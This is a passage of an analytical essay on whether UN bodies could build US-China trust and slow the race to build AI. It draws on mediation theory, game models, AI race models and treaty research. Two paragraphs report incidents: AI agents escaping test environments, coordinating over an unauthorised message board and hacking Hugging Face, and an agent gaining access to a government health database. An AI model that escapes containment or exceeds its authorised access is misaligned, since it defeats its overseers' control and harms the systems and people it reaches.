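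Trust in the body matters too. Suppose the government thinks it equally likely that the body is the capable inspector or the one that always reassures. A cheating rival would then get a clean report in 30 of its 50 situations, and the government's belief would rise only to about 63 per cent, so doubts about the body would remove more than half of the gain. Advocates of the UN are right that a trusted body is more useful than a distrusted one, but only if the body has information to report.

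Honest inspections raise trust on average only if the fear of exposure makes rivals more likely to comply. Before the report arrives, the government faces a 60 per cent chance that its confidence that its rival is complying will rise to 83 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance that it will fall to zero. The average is 50 per cent, the same as before the inspection, because an honest inspector reassures the partners of states that keep their promises but alarms the partners of states that do not.

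### Reputation and evidence that others can check

A body that expects to be asked to mediate again has more reason to tell the truth. In a repeated version of the model, Kydd assumes that a mediator loses its job if it vouches for a state that then cheats. The prospect of future work can keep the mediator honest even if it is somewhat biased or cares only about cooperation, but not if it is strongly biased. Kydd compares this to medieval trade fairs, where private judges kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing, and other merchants could consult these records before making a deal.

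Kydd suggests that long-term mediators at organisations such as the UN might have the same incentive. President Clinton had much less of it when he mediated between Israel and the Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, because a settlement would have brought an enormous reward and he might never get another such chance. But reputation works only if people eventually find out who cheated, and a secret training run, which is much harder to detect than a broken ceasefire, might stay hidden for years.

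Checkable evidence is a better basis for trust. Kydd's mediators can offer only their word, so whether a government believes them depends on what it thinks of their motives. If inspectors give a government measurements that its own experts can test, it can rely on the data even when it doubts the inspectors' motives. It still has to ask whether the inspectors left anything out.

Rivals must also be willing to give a body this role. In the formal model of *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states give authority to an international organisation only when their interests are already fairly close and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences. If that holds for AI, the governments that most need a trusted intermediary are the least likely to create one. But the model is about coordinating policies, and rivals may let a body check that they are keeping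 a narrow promise long before they let one coordinate their policies.

### What studies of mediators have found

Mediation in wars and crises comes closest to testing these theories. Fey and Ramsay cite an estimate that 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator. Two studies that Kydd cites suggest that mediation in general helps. William Dixon examined 640 disputes between states after the Second World War and found that mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own.

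The evidence is much less clear on whether neutral mediators do better. Patrick Regan found that conflicts within states lasted longer when interventions were neutral than when they were biased. This supports Kydd's first model only loosely, since intervention covers much more than mediation. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises from 1918 to 1988 and found that a challenger did worse when allied to the mediator. Kydd would expect this if biased mediators succeed by persuading their own side to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers and, as Kydd admits, may have used rewards and threats rather than information.

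Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston examined 364 mediation efforts after 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to succeed more often. This may be because shared ties make a mediator easier to believe, or because disputes within a bloc are easier to settle. Isak Svensson found that biased mediators in civil wars sometimes do better than neutral ones, and that it matters whether they favour the government or the rebels. He argues that biased mediators make sure a deal protects the side they favour, while neutral ones struggle to offer credible security guarantees.

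Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Beber also argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, the results of those who did mediate are a poor guide to what others could have achieved. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, suggests another reason simple comparisons may mislead. In its model, the parties reject mediators who are too biased, but the biased mediators they accept can be as effective as neutral ones.

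These studies do not show that neutrality is necessary or sufficient. They also test the second premise only roughly, because they mostly record whether the parties settled or stopped fighting. A party can sign a deal because it is exhausted, or because a great power pays it to, without trusting its enemy any more.

### What a UN body would need

Fey and Ramsay point out that a mediator has to acquire information before it can pass it on credibly. For AI, an inspector would need records of chips and electricity use, the right to enter data centres, and some way to look for undeclared sites. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. If a cheating government used hidden sites three times out of four, the inspector in the example above would detect only 20 per cent of the cheating, and a clean report would raise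 the probability that the government was complying from 50 per cent to just 56 per cent. Repeating the inspection would not help if the inspectors kept missing the same site.

The Panel only summarises existing research and does not have this kind of access. The UN also has no intelligence service to make up for this. Kydd notes that mediators such as the United States and Russia can use their own secret sources, but rivals have obvious reasons not to accept those two as judges of each other.

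Expertise is easier to find, but some experts have a conflict of interest. Inspectors would have to recognise, for example, when a developer has split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay below a limit. Many of the people who could recognise this are employed by the companies concerned. The body would need to hire some of them away or have independent specialists check their findings.

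The hardest thing to arrange may be a penalty for being wrong. In Kydd's repeated model, a mediator can always give a warning safely, because it loses its job only if it vouches for a side that cheats. A UN official's position is closer to the opposite, because accusing the United States or China could lose the organisation money and end the official's career, while a missed violation might never be discovered. It would help to publish the methods and the error rate, and to let experts from both countries re-examine the data. Secure terms of office would protect inspectors who report unwelcome findings. Governments would also need the power to replace a body that kept missing violations, but not one that had correctly accused them.

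## Whether trust in a common forum would reduce competition over AI

If a UN body led the United States and China to trust each other more, whether they competed less would depend on what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back. A government racing out of fear could slow down, but one racing to get ahead would see the other's restraint as a chance to win more easily.

### What states compete over

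Governments compete to build the most capable AI systems first, to gain a military advantage from them, to sell AI and chips abroad, and to have other countries adopt their rules. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that rivalry over technology, digital infrastructure and economic security was intensifying. Neither government mentioned this rivalry in its account of the meeting.

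A forum can most easily affect competition over rules, because states write many of their common rules in forums, but it does not always reduce that competition. Governments have a reason to fight over the wording of an international standard, because their own companies gain customers if it matches what those companies already do. A forum can also make trade easier, for example with a safety test that many countries accept, but companies would still compete for the same buyers.

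Capability and military advantage are harder for a forum to affect because they are relative, and two states cannot both be ahead. The states could agree on a limit, but each would want to know that the other was keeping to it.

### Two games

Two simple games show when trust matters. In each, two states choose at the same time whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. The numbers represent how much a state values each outcome.

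| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, which political scientists call an assurance game or a stag hunt, both states like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least two thirds. At even odds, racing is better, with an expected payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for restraint. Two states that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither thinks the other is likely enough to restrain itself.

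Trust in the inspector could determine whether a government's belief in its rival reaches the two-thirds threshold. In the earlier example, a clean report raised that belief to 83 per cent when the government trusted the inspector, but only to 63 per cent when it had doubts. The rival's belief must also reach two thirds, so the reports must convince both governments.

The second game, in which racing alone yields 5 points, is the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint still yields 4*p*, but racing now yields 3*p* + 2, which is higher for every possible *p*. As trust grows, the advantage of racing shrinks from 2 points to 1, so even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race.

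Penalties can turn the second game into the first. If a state that raced alone always lost 2 points, perhaps through trade sanctions, racing alone would be worth 3 points again. But a state incurs the penalty only if someone catches it cheating. If inspectors detect 80 per cent of cheating, the penalty must exceed 1.25 points to make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, and if they detect only 20 per cent, it must exceed 5 points.

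Repeated dealings can have the same effect. A state that cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later round if its rival responds by racing permanently. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the state values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. This reasoning fails if winning one round would settle the whole contest, as some people expect with AI.

Trust alone therefore reduces competition only in the first game. In the second, trust can help only after something else changes what the states stand to gain.

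### Which game AI competition resembles

People who favour racing usually have the second game in mind. They expect the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma but argues that racing sacrifices safety, that its supporters may overestimate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The first two points lower the value of racing alone, perhaps from 5 to below 4. If the third is right, a country that races should expect mutual racing, with a payoff of only 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human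 ability.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In standard investment theory, a company facing a risky and irreversible decision should wait longer the more a mistake would cost, but the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

These conclusions can be reconciled. Suppose that in the second game any racing, by one state or both, brings each of them an expected loss of 2 points from a shared disaster. A state then scores 3 points if it races alone, 0 if both race and −2 if it alone shows restraint. It should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, as in the first game. If the expected loss is 9 points, a likelihood of 20 per cent is enough. Fear of a disaster can therefore reduce the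 trust needed for restraint. Yet mutual racing remains stable however large the loss is, because a state that is certain its rival will race cannot avoid the expected loss by stopping and still gains 2 points by racing too.

The behaviour of the two governments does not show which game they are in, because suspicious states race in both. Their statements offer some hints. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This sounds like the second game, since the lead has value whatever China promises. Yet Bessent also said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, so the two countries may be in the second game over capability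 and the first over accidents. Or one government may be in the first game and the other in the second, in which case more trust would make only one of them hold back.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, challenges the usual assumption among advocates of the UN that shared information calms rivals. It models teams competing to build the first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in the model has a capability *c* between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and a disaster is equally bad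 for every team. The model also includes enmity, *e*. When *e* is zero, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and when *e* is one, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have the highest enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, not even its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, it chooses a level of safety equal to half its capability, and the average risk is one third. If both know both capabilities, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than the size of its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by being reckless. The average risk rises to about 42 per cent.

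Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous when teams are in a close race. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20 per cent. If each also knows the other's, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and the risk is 90 per cent. When the second team's capability is 0.4 instead, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 20 per cent to zero, because the leader knows it has time to be careful.

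The United States and China might most easily give a common body the modest task of measuring what the newest AI systems can do. A published comparison might let the leader relax if the gap were wide, or alarm both governments if it were narrow. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. That does not establish how wide the gap between their AI systems is, because a country can be well behind in chips and much closer in the quality of its models.

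One objection to the model is that it covers information about capability but not about compliance. Each team chooses only once, and the teams cannot sign an agreement or check each other's safety. The model therefore leaves out reports that a rival is keeping a promise, which are the kind that help in the first game. It also assumes that every team knows how a given level of safety changes the risk. Real governments disagree about this, so evidence that convinced rival governments of a serious danger could make them more careful.

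The assumption that safety always slows developers down is also questionable. A developer whose systems keep failing may lose time and customers, so some safety work could save as much time and money as it takes. *To regulate or not* (2019) still assumes that precautions take time and resources, but it changes who suffers from an accident. In its model, the risk falls only on careless developers, which gives them a selfish reason to take care. The model also distinguishes near prizes from distant ones, because a careless developer has to survive more rounds of risk to reach a distant prize. Real accidents fall between the two models, since they can harm the developer, its customers and strangers abroad.

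The strongest support for a common forum in this literature comes from the model's enmity term, *e*, which measures how much each side minds the other's success. When both sides' capabilities are known, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.2 raises safety from 0.1 to 0.5 and cuts the risk of disaster from 90 to 50 per cent. If habits of cooperation formed at the UN reduced enmity between governments, they could make a race safer without stopping it. The model does not cover how a forum would reduce enmity, and a yearly two-day meeting is unlikely to do so.

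### What a UN platform could supply

At present, the UN is best at supplying shared evidence. In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the brief's central case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments had an account from a UN body within about two months. In the second game, such evidence about danger can lower the amount of trust that restraint requires.

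Incident reports would have to reach governments much faster. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents this as a way to spare each country from building its own monitoring system. No UN rule currently requires governments or companies to report such incidents to the Panel.

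Common standards would make governments' promises clearer. If two governments promise to test models before release, they may have different tests in mind and later accuse each other of cheating. ITU already writes technical standards, and Bogdan-Martin argued in September that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements. ITU's standards are voluntary, though, so a company can meet one and still race its competitors.

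Both games depend on verification, and the UN has no system of verification for AI. In the first game, verification gives each government a reason to believe the other. In the second, states cannot penalise cheating until someone detects it. The governments that control access to data centres and company records have not offered that access to the UN. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to change anything materially at the UN in the short run. The review in 2027 or 2028 could give the Panel and the Dialogue "more teeth", and any member may propose a new resolution before then.

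### The Security Council and the bilateral channel

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the leaders' gathering at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that the subject belongs to the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in cyber security, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

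The United States and China attended the same meeting and heard the same case, but took opposite positions on what the forum was for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador supported a larger international role.

Two days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed outside the UN to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the next round would take place by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave the same terms. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according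 to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The Council meeting cannot have given the two governments the idea, because Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan three days earlier, on 20 September (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks left out American export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The UN may still have helped by bringing the subject to ministers' attention, but the two governments did not need it as a go-between.

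They did not need much trust either. Bessent said the protocols should cover runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, both governments would want China to know that. Such a warning is useful even to states that keep racing. It still requires some trust, because a government could call a deliberate attack an accident, and the warning alone would not show whether that was true.

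### What came of the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round, which he linked to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, the United States expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, sharing test methods is safer than sharing results because a method does not reveal who is ahead. But a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

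Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is the most substantial result so far, and it concerns a subject that the UN's two AI bodies are not allowed to discuss. However, it is known mainly from one side's description, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. A human who approves every suggestion a machine makes would also technically satisfy it.

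It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue due that month. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the two sides should discuss next, appeared on 24 November with a caption that still listed the dialogue as scheduled for November. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks after the summit mentions neither a session nor a working channel. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

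Competition over capability continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. So far the two governments have cooperated on accidents and on human control of weapons while competing as hard as before over computing power. We would expect this if accidents resemble the first game and capability the second, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three months of diplomacy, and both governments also wanted a trade truce.

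### Who sets the pace, and who needs a say

Many people conclude that the pace of AI is up to two states and a few companies. The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the governments that host them. Bessent put the responsibility on the companies, saying they could slow down whenever they liked. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but offered little detail.

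If companies in the same country are racing each other, trust between governments will not stop them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the risk of disaster can depend heavily on the number of competitors. In the example above, there was no risk with two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability. With five such teams, each chooses a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. The American and Chinese governments can regulate their own companies, but the UN cannot. Oweke complains that the companies ask governments to unite on safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it.

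One argument for giving other countries a say is that they bear some of the risk, even if including them does nothing to slow the leaders down. On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not entitle Australia to a warning. Dad does not expect the UN to slow the race, but wants it to ensure that the rest of the world is "not simply the track" for it.

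Trust in a common forum might not slow countries' development of AI. As Stokel-Walker notes, governments want different things from AI, and some gain more than others from rapid development. A country that hopes for cheap medical or farming tools may oppose a limit that the two leading countries would accept. There is therefore a strong case for starting with those two when seeking a first agreement on restraint.

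The United States and China would find it harder to make a limit on AI training last without other countries. The American rules on overseas data centres exist because a company can rent computing power in one country and use it from another. If the two governments agreed to cap their largest training runs, inspectors who could enter only American and Chinese sites would miss any run that a company had moved abroad. Each government would then have less reason to believe a report that the other was complying. To inspect data centres elsewhere, they would need the consent of the host countries.

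## What universal membership adds and what it costs

Universal membership would give every country that hosts foreign data centres a seat in talks on limiting AI training, so none would need to be invited. But membership does not guarantee that a state will send delegates, that its delegates will influence decisions, or that those who do will speak for the people whom AI affects.

### Who attends and who has a say

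According to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the United States kept away from the first Dialogue in Geneva or stayed on its margins. It still kept its influence, since American policies, as they point out, often shape the positions of smaller or closely aligned countries.

Many countries with less influence took part more fully. Before the meeting, the co-chairs asked governments and others for suggestions, including on how the Dialogue should work. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. Aneja and Gupta welcome this but say it is unclear how far the organisers will use the suggestions. One way to measure influence would be to trace which suggestions reach the agenda in May 2027.

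A government may also represent its people badly. Companies and civil society groups take part in many AI forums, but Natorski finds that states still decide the agenda and the commitments. People whose government uses AI to spy on them can hardly expect its delegates to raise the matter, and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions in Geneva. The Assembly's voting rule also makes representation uneven, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

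The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD principles, similar principles from the G20 group of large economies, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. For the convention, the advisory body counted the countries that drafted the text rather than those that had endorsed it. It did not count countries as taking part just because they belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Of the 75 countries that had joined at least one initiative, 44 had joined only one or two.

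The number of excluded countries depends on which initiatives are counted. Dropping the G7 statement would leave it at 118, because every G7 member had endorsed the other texts too. But the advisory body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting that as endorsement would have reduced the number to zero without showing who shaped the texts.

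The figure also counts states rather than people. The 118 countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's members but have well under half of the world's population, since the G20's members alone have more than half. The figure can therefore suggest that more people are excluded than actually are, though this does not make their exclusion fair.

Later publications have repeated the figure of 118 or made broader claims without a new count. ITU wrote in 2025 that over 100 countries "have no meaningful voice in AI governance", but this is a claim about influence, which is much harder to measure. ITU also said that India and the African Union actively helped shape the outcome of the Paris summit. A new count would probably be lower than 118, because 38 countries, including Ethiopia and Tanzania, have since founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN.

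Even a delegation that attends every meeting may lack the knowledge to influence the discussion. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues observe that governments of small, poor countries often lack expertise and the money to develop it. Their paper covers treaties in general, but the gap in AI is wide. More than 150 countries have no data centres for AI work, according to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, so their officials may have few local specialists to consult. Camelli and de Mooij also warn that small states may end up negotiating with companies whose technical advantages give them political influence.

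A universal body can reduce this disadvantage. The Panel gives every delegation the same free summary of research, although a ministry still needs someone who can judge how a proposed rule would affect its own country. A single forum also saves time. Camelli and de Mooij put the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025, and a ministry with two officials working on technology can follow only a few of them.

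Small states can also gain influence by joining a coalition, though often one that a great power leads. At the UN, a Group of Friends is an informal group of states that promotes a subject. The United States and Morocco lead one on AI for sustainable development, and China and Zambia lead another on helping countries build AI capacity. Both great powers chose a subject that matters to developing countries, which suggests they want those countries' support and will offer something for it. But neither group focuses on restraint in building the most advanced systems. Morocco and Zambia may see proposals early and help shape them, but being co-leaders does not prove that they can change what Washington or Beijing wants.

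### Why a larger group may do less

The usual argument against large groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who published it in 1965. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action* that when something benefits everyone in a large group, people gain whether or not they contribute, and no one's individual effort can secure it.

Suppose a warning system for AI incidents costs 10 points to run and yields benefits worth 100, shared equally among the members. In a group of seven, each member gains about 14 points, so any one of them would pay the whole cost rather than go without. In a group of 193, each gains about half a point, so nobody would pay alone.

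In practice, countries rarely benefit equally. A country that would receive 30 of the 100 points would pay for the system no matter how many others benefited. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The Panel's finances loosely fit this description, because three governments and one private fund paid for a preliminary report that every country can use.

*Paradox of Group Size* (Oliver, 2014) argues that Olson's theory conflicts with empirical findings. Those findings make sense because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. In the warning-system example, the larger group does worse because it divides the same 100 points among more members. But one country can read a scientific report without leaving less for the others. If only one state in fifty valued a report enough to pay for it alone, a group of 193 would contain about four such states,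 and a group of seven would probably contain none. Olson's argument is therefore weaker for shared knowledge than for a fixed fund.

Governments after 1945 did not treat large numbers as a fatal obstacle either. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes an "impulse to universality" in the institutions of that period. The International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set requirements for joining, but these were modest enough that poorer and weaker states could hope to take part. Smaller groups still did much of the bargaining inside these bodies. Kahler cites one scholar who thought the great powers remained predominant in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, and two who gave more credit to the Cairns Group, a coalition of agricultural exporters.

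The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that bodies that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, ordered by how much pollution each prefers to emit. The members vote on a single limit, and the result is the middle member's preferred level. If all eleven join, the limit is the sixth state's preferred level. If only the five that prefer to emit least join, it is the third state's, which is stricter.

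A loose limit that many states accept can change more than a strict limit that few accept. Suppose the cleanest state emits 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 11, and no state responds to a limit by polluting more. A limit of 3 among the five cleanest states removes only 3 units, because three of them already meet it. A limit of 6 for all eleven removes 15. The large agreement is deeper, if depth means how much the parties do that they would not have done anyway. Starting small would achieve more if the other six states later accepted the limit of 3, which would bring the total cut to 36 units.

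A code of conduct for AI developers in G7 countries adds little if those developers already follow its rules, however strict the wording. It could still achieve a great deal if developers elsewhere later adopted it.

### How much of the activity a rule covers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how breadth and depth combine. Suppose the risk from AI is proportional to the computing power that developers use. If countries with 60 per cent of the world's computing power adopted a strict rule that halved the risk there, the total risk would fall by 30 per cent. If all countries adopted a weaker rule, the total might fall by 10 per cent.

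| Rule | Computing power covered | Cut in risk where it applies | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, before developers move | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Strict rule, after developers move | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Weak rule in every country | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The strict rule removes three times as much risk as the weak one if developers stay where they are. If two thirds of the covered activity moves abroad, the strict rule covers only 20 per cent of computing power, and the two rules remove the same amount of risk. If more than that leaves, the weak rule does better.

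Movement on that scale would take time, because new data centres need buildings, electricity and scarce chips. Renting computing power abroad is quicker, but a small group could slow that too if its members control the supply of chips.

The actual distribution of computing power favours a small group more than the example does, provided the group includes the countries with the most. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so if they halved the risk from their share, the total would fall by about 45 per cent. If only the other UN members did so, it would fall by at most 5 per cent.

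A country's computing power is a poor measure of some risks, though. A criminal can misuse an AI model in a country with no large data centre, and once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the developer's home government can do little about copies abroad. For tracing incidents and stopping misuse, the number of countries that cooperate may matter more than their share of computing power.

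### When states may take on different obligations

Gilligan argues that the trade-off in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model comes from its assumption that all states must accept the same limit. If two states want a clean sea and a third cares much less, admitting the third does not require the first two to pollute more, because the third only wants a generous limit for itself. All three gain from a treaty that sets low limits for the first two and a higher one for the third, as long as the third still has to cut its pollution.

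In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty, and every state it invites must accept. If it invites everyone, the total falls to about 2.2 units, even though the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the four commit to leaving the fifth out, the total falls only to about 3.5. The three invited states also cut less in the smaller treaty, emitting 0.33 units each instead of 0.11. In the larger treaty, they benefit from the fifth state's cut, so the proposer can ask more of them.

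The fifth state would do better outside a treaty among the other four, because it would benefit from their cuts without making its own. The model leaves out this serious difficulty by assuming that a single refusal stops the treaty and sends everyone back to bargaining. Gilligan admits that this is a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force once enough states have ratified them. A government that hoped to overtake its rivals in AI would have the same temptation to stay out while they slowed down.

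An AI agreement could still give countries different obligations. Countries with leading developers could require tests before release, countries with large data centres could report who rents them, and all countries could report serious incidents. Each new member would then add information or coverage without weakening the leading countries' commitments.

This is an argument for including every relevant state, which may be far fewer than 193. Gilligan points out that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea needs only the countries that border the sea. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals it restricted. The United States and China together have more than 82 per cent of the computing power in the biggest AI supercomputers.

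But the list of relevant states can grow. By 1989 only fourteen developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, and Kahler saw this as a real threat to the agreement because some of the largest future consumers of the chemicals it restricted were in the developing world. Similarly, a country with no large data centres today may host many in ten years. Admitting it early could be easier than persuading it to accept limits after its companies have come to depend on having none.

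Some agreements work only if everyone adopts the same policy. Gilligan's examples include the European Union's common external tariff and its single currency, where governments discussed letting a committed core go first. A safety test that every country recognises would be similar, because part of its value would come from being the same everywhere. The trade-off may well return here, since including more countries could mean settling for an easier test.

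Separate deals fit each state better than a single agreement but take much more negotiating. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives by offering every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance would be for that state. But one leading country would need 192 bilateral agreements to cover the rest of the UN. Grouping countries into a few classes, perhaps by how much computing power they host, would avoid most of that negotiating but fit each country less closely.

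The trade-off between breadth and depth may also depend on timing. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that it exists in a group's first trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements, because a large group's preferences differ more at the first stage. Governments have only begun to write binding rules for AI, so if the pattern carries over from trade, wide participation would reduce the depth of agreements most now.

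### What happened to demanding environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer countries. They examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, and recorded whether each included features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help. They then counted the countries that had ratified each one by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model controlled for the subject of each treaty and how long it had been open.

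Treaties with specific targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them, as the trade-off would predict. But provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications, and those offering financial or technical help to all members had 79 per cent more. Treaties that offered help specifically to developing countries had 648 per cent more, or about seven and a half times as many.

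These effects multiply in the model, so a treaty with both specific targets and help for developing countries would have about five times as many ratifications as one with neither. That can apply only to treaties that would otherwise have few members, since there are fewer than 200 countries. Even so, it suggests that negotiators can offset the deterrent effect of a demanding rule by offering something in return.

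The finding on monitoring offers limited reassurance about AI, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty mentioned monitoring. They acknowledge that many of the provisions may have been too weak to deter anyone. Inspectors seeking access to a secret training run would be asking for much more. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of world trade bodies, measures depth by the extra trade that joint membership produces rather than by the treaty text. An equivalent study of AI would compare how developers in member and non-member countries test their systems.

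The data also have a selection problem, because they include only treaties that governments managed to conclude, and negotiators may have kept the hardest problems off the agenda or weakened the targets to attract more members. Bernauer and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries from joining. The estimated effect of financial help may be too large, because negotiators are most likely to offer help when they already need many developing countries to join.

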